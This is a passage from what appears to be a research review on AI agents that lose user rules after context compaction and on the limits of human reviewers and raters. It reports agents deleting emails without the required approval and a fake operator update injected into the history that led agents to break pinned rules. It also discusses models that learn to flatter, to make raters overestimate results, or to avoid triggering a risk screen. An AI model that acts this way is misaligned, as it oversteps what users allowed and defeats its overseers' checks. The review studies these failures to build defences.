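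Hard inference explains the losses in these experiments less convincingly, because most of the rules were plain sentences, such as a ban on sending emails. It may be harder to recognise that a passing remark is a standing rule, and that nobody has since withdrawn it, than to read it. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples if V isn't too complex, so researchers could fix one small model as the reader and measure how much it can predict about required approvals from the history and from the summary.

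### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different responses to a change in the set-up.

| Why the rule is missing | Change that should help | Change that should hardly matter |
|---|---|---|
| Too little room | A higher limit on length | Moving the rule within the history |
| Too low a price on losing it | Training the summariser to keep rules, at the same length | A higher limit that summaries don't reach |
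| Overlooked in a long history | Summarising shorter stretches | A higher limit on length |
| Too much inference | A plain restatement of what now applies | Moving the rule within the history |

A more direct test would be to question the summariser before the software discards the history. If the model can list a rule that its summary left out, it had found the rule but given it too little weight. If it can't, the experimenter could show it only the message that contains the rule. A model that recognises the rule there must have overlooked it in the full history, while a model that still misses it has a problem with inference. The experimenter would have to repeat this over many histories, because a single poor summary may be due to chance.

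Nobody has run the whole sequence, but Wang and colleagues have tested something close to its last step. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, one user message at a time and asked whether it contained a lasting constraint. The model identified between 90% and 95% of the rules, so plain rules are easy to recognise in isolation, even for a fairly small model. Ordinary losses are therefore most likely to occur because models give rules too little weight or overlook them in a long history. Limited space probably adds to these losses where developers allow only a few dozen words.

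### Keeping rules outside the summary

Pinning works whether the summariser ignored the rule or missed it, so its success shows only that the rule can fit. Pinning also didn't make the models overcautious. In a separate test of 84 permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, models completed 99% with a pinned rule and 90% with the full history.

Chen reports that pinning has limits. It only works for rules the software can quote, so it can't protect an understanding that nobody put into words. Later text that appears to cancel a pinned rule can also lead the agent to break it. When a tool's output included a notice that the policy no longer applied, and the software then summarised that notice, violations occurred in only 2% of cases. But a message in the recent history that posed as an update from the operator raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as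 one that no conversation could override reduced this to 10%. The agent still has the rule, but it can't tell whether the person revoking it has the authority. Chen concludes that genuine updates need a channel outside the text that the model reads.

Pinning also requires choosing what to pin, which Wang and colleagues' extractor does automatically. After each user message, it adds any new constraint to a separate list, which the software attaches to the summary at compaction. This raised correct choices in the two-option test from about 54% to 93–96%, without any change to the summariser.

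The extractor reads only what the user writes. If the lawyer's request to approve price changes reached the assistant as an email in the mailbox, the extractor would miss it. Chen found that rules from such sources do get lost. Compaction raised violations by 33 percentage points when the rule came from a tool's output and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. The extractor was also weakest, at 88%, on rules about permitted actions, which matter most to oversight. It leaves out duplicates but has no step for deleting a rule that the user has withdrawn. An assistant's list could therefore include both the ban on discounts and last week's exception, and the assistant would have to work out which one applies.

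### Restating the rule

Repeating the instruction in the recreated inbox incident reduced unauthorised deletions from 30% of sessions to 13%. Missing information can't explain the deletions in the remaining 13% of sessions, because the rule was in the newest message. In one of these sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

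Part of the problem may be false information that the summary added. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails. The agent then has to follow the restated rule despite a false description of its task. This may partly explain why restating the rule worked less well than Chen's pinning, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks. A developer who only checks that a summary contains the rule would miss this kind of error.

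### Archives the agent can search

Colaco and Lahjouji recommend never permanently discarding information that would be hard to recover, and their archive preserved facts far better than their summaries did. But the question in that test named the fact to look for. A manager who tells the assistant to send a draft doesn't mention that a rule might apply, so the assistant has to infer that one might before it searches for it.

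Salle and colleagues tested an archive that gave agents less guidance. Their software saved the full history to a file before each compaction and noted the file's location in the summary. This didn't raise task scores. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, two models scored about the same as with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores don't measure whether agents recovered their rules, but they show that access to the full history doesn't always help. An archive would probably protect rules better if the software searched it before every consequential action, instead of leaving the agent to decide when to search.

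### Approval outside the model

The deletion tool in the inbox experiment worked as soon as the agent called it, so the instruction to wait was the only safeguard. A developer could instead block the tool until the manager presses a button. Sending a contract could work the same way, with the lawyer's approval recorded in a database that the assistant can't edit. The agent may still forget the rule, but the result would be a blocked request instead of a lost email.

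This remedy doesn't depend on why the agent forgot, so it is useful in practice but can't test the theories. It also covers only what the developer foresaw. Software can easily block a deletion or a payment above a set amount, but it can't easily enforce an instruction to avoid hinting at a discount. An agent with a general tool for running commands may also be able to delete the emails without the usual deletion tool, so the limit must cover deletion by any means.

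### Larger context windows

A larger context window postpones compaction, and one large enough for the entire history would solve the problem if lack of room were the only cause. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 tokens to 380,000, GPT-5.3-Codex went from about 28 compactions per run to fewer than one. Its PaperBench score rose from 0.38 to about 0.60 once the threshold reached 260,000 tokens, but newer models with larger windows showed no measurable gain.

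But Wang and colleagues' tests with full histories show that a rule can lose most of its influence without any compaction. Other long tasks show a similar decline. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 with a million-token window on documents that fit easily inside it. On OOLONG-synth, which asks for counts and comparisons across a whole document, its score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.48 at 320,000. On RULER, which mostly involves finding particular items, its score stayed near 0.95 throughout. The samples were small, with 30 OOLONG questions at each length, but the contrast suggests that a large window helps an agent more when the task specifies what to find than when the agent has to take account of everything.

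Sandlund instead trained a model to divide the work. The model can read a slice of the document or start a fresh copy of itself with a smaller task, and no copy sees more than 8,000 tokens. A much smaller model trained this way scored 0.47 on the longest OOLONG documents, about the same as GPT-5.4. It did worse where its copies passed on too little information. On a RULER task to find the most common words, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.18 as the documents grew, because it discarded some of the counts when combining the copies' results.

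An email assistant built like this would face the compaction problem again at every handover. Each copy receives the system prompt automatically, but the copy that delegates a task writes the rest of the instructions. A rule that the manager gave in an ordinary message reaches the copy that sends the email only if every copy in between passes it on.

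## What if the overseer's attention is limited too?

Blocking a tool until the manager approves its use protects the inbox only if the manager reads the request before approving it. People's attention also matters earlier, in training, where their feedback determines how heavily each error is penalized. If raters can't see a distinction, or don't make the effort to look for it, their feedback won't reward the model for keeping it, however much capacity the model has.

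### The overseer as a channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models a person who gives feedback as a channel with two stages:

U → H → Y

U is what people really want in a given case, H is the judgement the rater forms, and Y is the feedback the rater gives. The model sees Y and the context S, but not H. Each stage has a capacity, the most information it can pass on in that context:

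C(cognitive) = max I(U;H|S) and C(articulation) = max I(H;Y|S)

By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information about U than either stage lets through. The total capacity C is therefore the smaller of the two, averaged over contexts. Cao expects judgement to be the tighter limit in most cases.

Suppose the email assistant answers questions about clients' credit limits. Its replies are either good or bad, and it has either looked up the limit or guessed by reusing last year's figure. If the four combinations are equally common, identifying one takes 2 bits. A rater who reads only the reply can tell good from bad without error, but can't tell a checked figure from a guessed one, so the rater's judgement carries 1 bit, about quality. Replacing a yes/no rating with a five-point scale raises the articulation capacity from 1 bit to 2.3, but the rating still carries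 only 1 bit because the rater has nothing more to report.

Suppose that looking up the limit takes time, which lowers the reward by 0.1. Last year's figure is wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong figure loses the company 10. The true value of checking is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per reply, but its value in the ratings is −0.1. If the assistant checks half the time by default and the divergence penalty λ is 0.1, training on the true values would make it check 98% of the time. Training on the ratings makes it check 27% of the time, or 0.7% if λ is 0.02.

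### A floor and a ceiling on the loss

Cao derives a lower bound on the average loss from Fano's inequality. It assumes M equally likely targets, each with an action that loses at most ε, and requires that acting on the wrong target always loses at least ε + Δ. With C in bits,

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × [1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M]

or zero if the bracket is negative. With 16 targets, a loss of 1 for every mistake and 1 bit of capacity, the average loss is at least 0.5. For the four kinds of reply, the bound is zero and sets no limit. The bound also depends only on how many bits get through, so it can't show that the missing bit is the one about checking.

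The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't bring the loss below the floor. This follows because, in the model, each case has its own target and the learner gets one piece of feedback about it. When several people judge the same case, their combined feedback can be more accurate than one person's. If each rater is right 60% of the time about whether a figure was checked, and they err independently, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. Adding raters doesn't help if each is right only half the time.

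The upper bound is a PAC-Bayes bound, a standard guarantee about how a trained model will do on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss ≤ training loss + √[(KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of labels, and KL is the divergence between the range of models that training produces and a range fixed in advance. Cao shows that, on average, KL is at most

mC + m I(U;S) + ρ + KL₀

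The capacity C is now in nats. ρ limits what the model picks up about its particular training data beyond what people want. KL₀ compares the models' distribution, averaged over all possible data sets, with the distribution fixed in advance. The result assumes the cases are independent. The two bounds concern the same loss only if the training data come from the M targets above and the training loss equals the expected true loss given the feedback.

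This ceiling is of little practical use. If KL is as large as the formula allows, dividing by 2m leaves a term of at least √(C/2), which more labels don't shrink. With 1 bit of capacity, this term is 0.59, while the largest possible loss is 1. A higher capacity also raises the ceiling, although better feedback should reduce the loss. Cao also suggests that once a model has learned everything the feedback reveals about U, further optimisation fits the raters' quirks, which might explain why models flatter people. The paper has no experiments to test this interpretation.

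### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, uses rational inattention to model raters who choose between two responses. The log odds that a rater prefers one response are

η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better it would seem after full consideration, β is the rater's attention and η is a habit, such as favouring longer answers. An even split can mean that the responses are about equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. The usual reward model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. When attention is low, halving it quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which response is better, and with no attention at all the labels carry no information about Δ.

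Uneven attention from raters can make a reward model rank responses wrongly even when most raters are right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, response A is best, B is second and C is worst. Raters slightly prefer A to B and A to C, but their preference for B over C is five times as strong because that difference is easy to see. A reward model fitted to all three comparisons ranks B above A. In the same way, it could rank a reply with a guessed figure above a plain reply with a checked one.

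This is theory, but Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The votes contain cycles that no single reward score can reproduce and that sampling noise doesn't explain. Uneven attention would cause such cycles, but differences in taste among the voters could too.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers raters who see only part of what the AI did. It proves that if the behaviour that earns the best feedback isn't truly the best, it either makes raters overestimate the results more than the best behaviour would, gives up real performance to make good work more visible, or does both.

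### A manager who pays for attention

In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) simulated a manager whose payoff falls by λ for each bit of information used to set pay. This economic model of employment provides no evidence about current AI systems, but it shows how those being supervised may respond to what a supervisor ignores.

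In the simpler version, the manager announces how pay will depend on output, and one worker then chooses how hard to work. The harder it is for the manager to be attentive, the flatter the pay schedule becomes and the less profit the manager makes, though the worker can end up better off. Pay flattens fastest when the worker responds unreliably to incentives, since attention then helps the manager less.

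The longer version has four workers, each with one of five levels of ability that the manager can't see. Output equals hours × (ability + effort). The manager sees hours and total output automatically but has to use attention to learn each worker's output and effort. When individual output is hard to observe, the manager pays workers of different ability more similar wages, and average wages rise.

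If the manager ignores effort instead, less able workers try harder early on so that their output looks like that of more able ones, and the more able respond by trying harder too. Wages hardly change, so the manager gains from the extra work. An AI agent might similarly put effort into appearing capable if its overseer sees its results but not how it got them. However, the extra effort in the model produces real output, while an AI agent might only make its work look better.

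The simulated manager is most attentive at the start, because ability is fixed and early information stays useful. An overseer who checks a new agent closely and then relaxes is also assuming that the agent will stay the same. That assumption fails if an update or a lost instruction changes the agent's behaviour.

### Does more review make an agent safer?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the trade-off between asking a reviewer more often and tiring the reviewer. A language model with some fixed rules scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With C at 25, the 30th review is 90% reliable and the 65th is only 20% reliable.

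| Reviews before fatigue starts (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the result follows largely from that assumption. In this model, a review can make only later reviews less reliable, so asking about routine actions does harm because they come before dangerous ones in the queue. If the software could present the riskiest actions first, adding routine ones at the end would not let any more dangerous actions through. It can do this for a batch of drafts, but not for an agent that needs each answer before its next step.

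Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage builds up over time. They draw on an older idea that the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan, developers count the approval as success, and training makes later plans even easier to skim. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could shift raters' judgements in one direction for long periods, and that collecting more labels wouldn't remove this error. Both the feedback loop and the effect of stress are hypotheses.

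Measurements of reviewers at work show something similar to habituation, but its cause is uncertain. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates while it ran, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

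Fatigue can't fully explain why people approve unwanted actions, because they also do so after very few requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They had fewer requests to answer, but 60% of the overreaching actions went through. Most of their rules required the agent to ask, and they usually said yes. Some participants may have been happy with the extra actions, so not every approval was necessarily an oversight.

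Requests can also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do (some reports had both problems). These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often review works.

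### Splitting the task into smaller questions

A developer could replace the single overall rating with separate questions about whether the reply is good and whether the assistant looked up the credit limit. If the rater can see the assistant's log, the two answers can carry the full 2 bits. Splitting the rating lets the rater report more information and directs their attention to a distinction that an overall score would miss, but it doesn't help if they still see only the reply.

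Reviewing actions one at a time can hide a problem that lies in their combination. Suppose the assistant may offer discounts of up to 10% and offers the same client 5% in each of three emails, for a total of 15%. A reviewer who sees one email at a time will approve all three. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study of this problem in which 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions using four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contain the same facts, but one lists them by time and the other links them to their combined consequence. Comparing these two tests whether organisation makes information more usable when the amount stays the same.

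### Using AI to help the reviewer

An AI helper that reads the assistant's log can tell the rater that no lookup took place. The helper can restore the missing bit because it gives the rater another route to the facts. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) makes the general theoretical point that several AI debaters can increase the information that reaches a person, but further processing of one AI's output can't. A helper that sees only the finished reply can make problems easier to spot, but it can't add information about whether the figure was checked.

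The helper's own errors are harder to remove. *ABC-Align* (2026) notes that errors in AI-produced labels also tend to be systematic. It cites a 2025 proof that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction method can cut the number of trustworthy labels needed by more than half. A helper trained on the original ratings would also learn to ignore checking, and might report what the rater would believe instead of what is true. In Yan's study, an automatic reviewer let through about 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than people did when they decided on each action.

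### Checking the riskiest cases

The manager can use a quick screen to choose which actions to check carefully. Suppose ten of the assistant's 1,000 actions are forbidden and the manager can check 48. Random checks find 0.5 of the ten on average. A screen that flags 80% of forbidden actions and 4% of permitted ones selects about 48 actions, eight of them forbidden, so the manager finds about 16 times as many with the same number of checks.

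You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on this gain. If a fraction p of cases is worth checking, and the screen provides J bits about whether a case is one of them, then among the fraction α that a person checks,

share worth checking ≤ p + √[J ln 2 / (2α)]

A better screen therefore helps most when careful checks are scarce. The bound is loose for rare events. The screen above provides about 0.029 bits per action, and at that rate the formula would allow 22 forbidden actions among the 48 checked, although only ten exist. The bound also assumes that nobody adapts to the screen, but an agent that learned what triggers a check could avoid it.

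Sampling by risk directs the manager's attention, but that won't help if the manager can't recognise an unapproved discount. Such sampling also does little to catch the two forbidden actions that the screen missed, since checking ten unflagged actions at random has only about a 2% chance of finding either of them.

Before relying on any of these remedies, an operator can test whether reviewers notice a particular distinction. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The email assistant's developer could add replies containing guessed figures to the raters' queue. If the raters approve them as often as replies with checked figures, their ratings don't reward the assistant for checking. The planted replies take up some of the raters' attention, so the developer has to use them sparingly.
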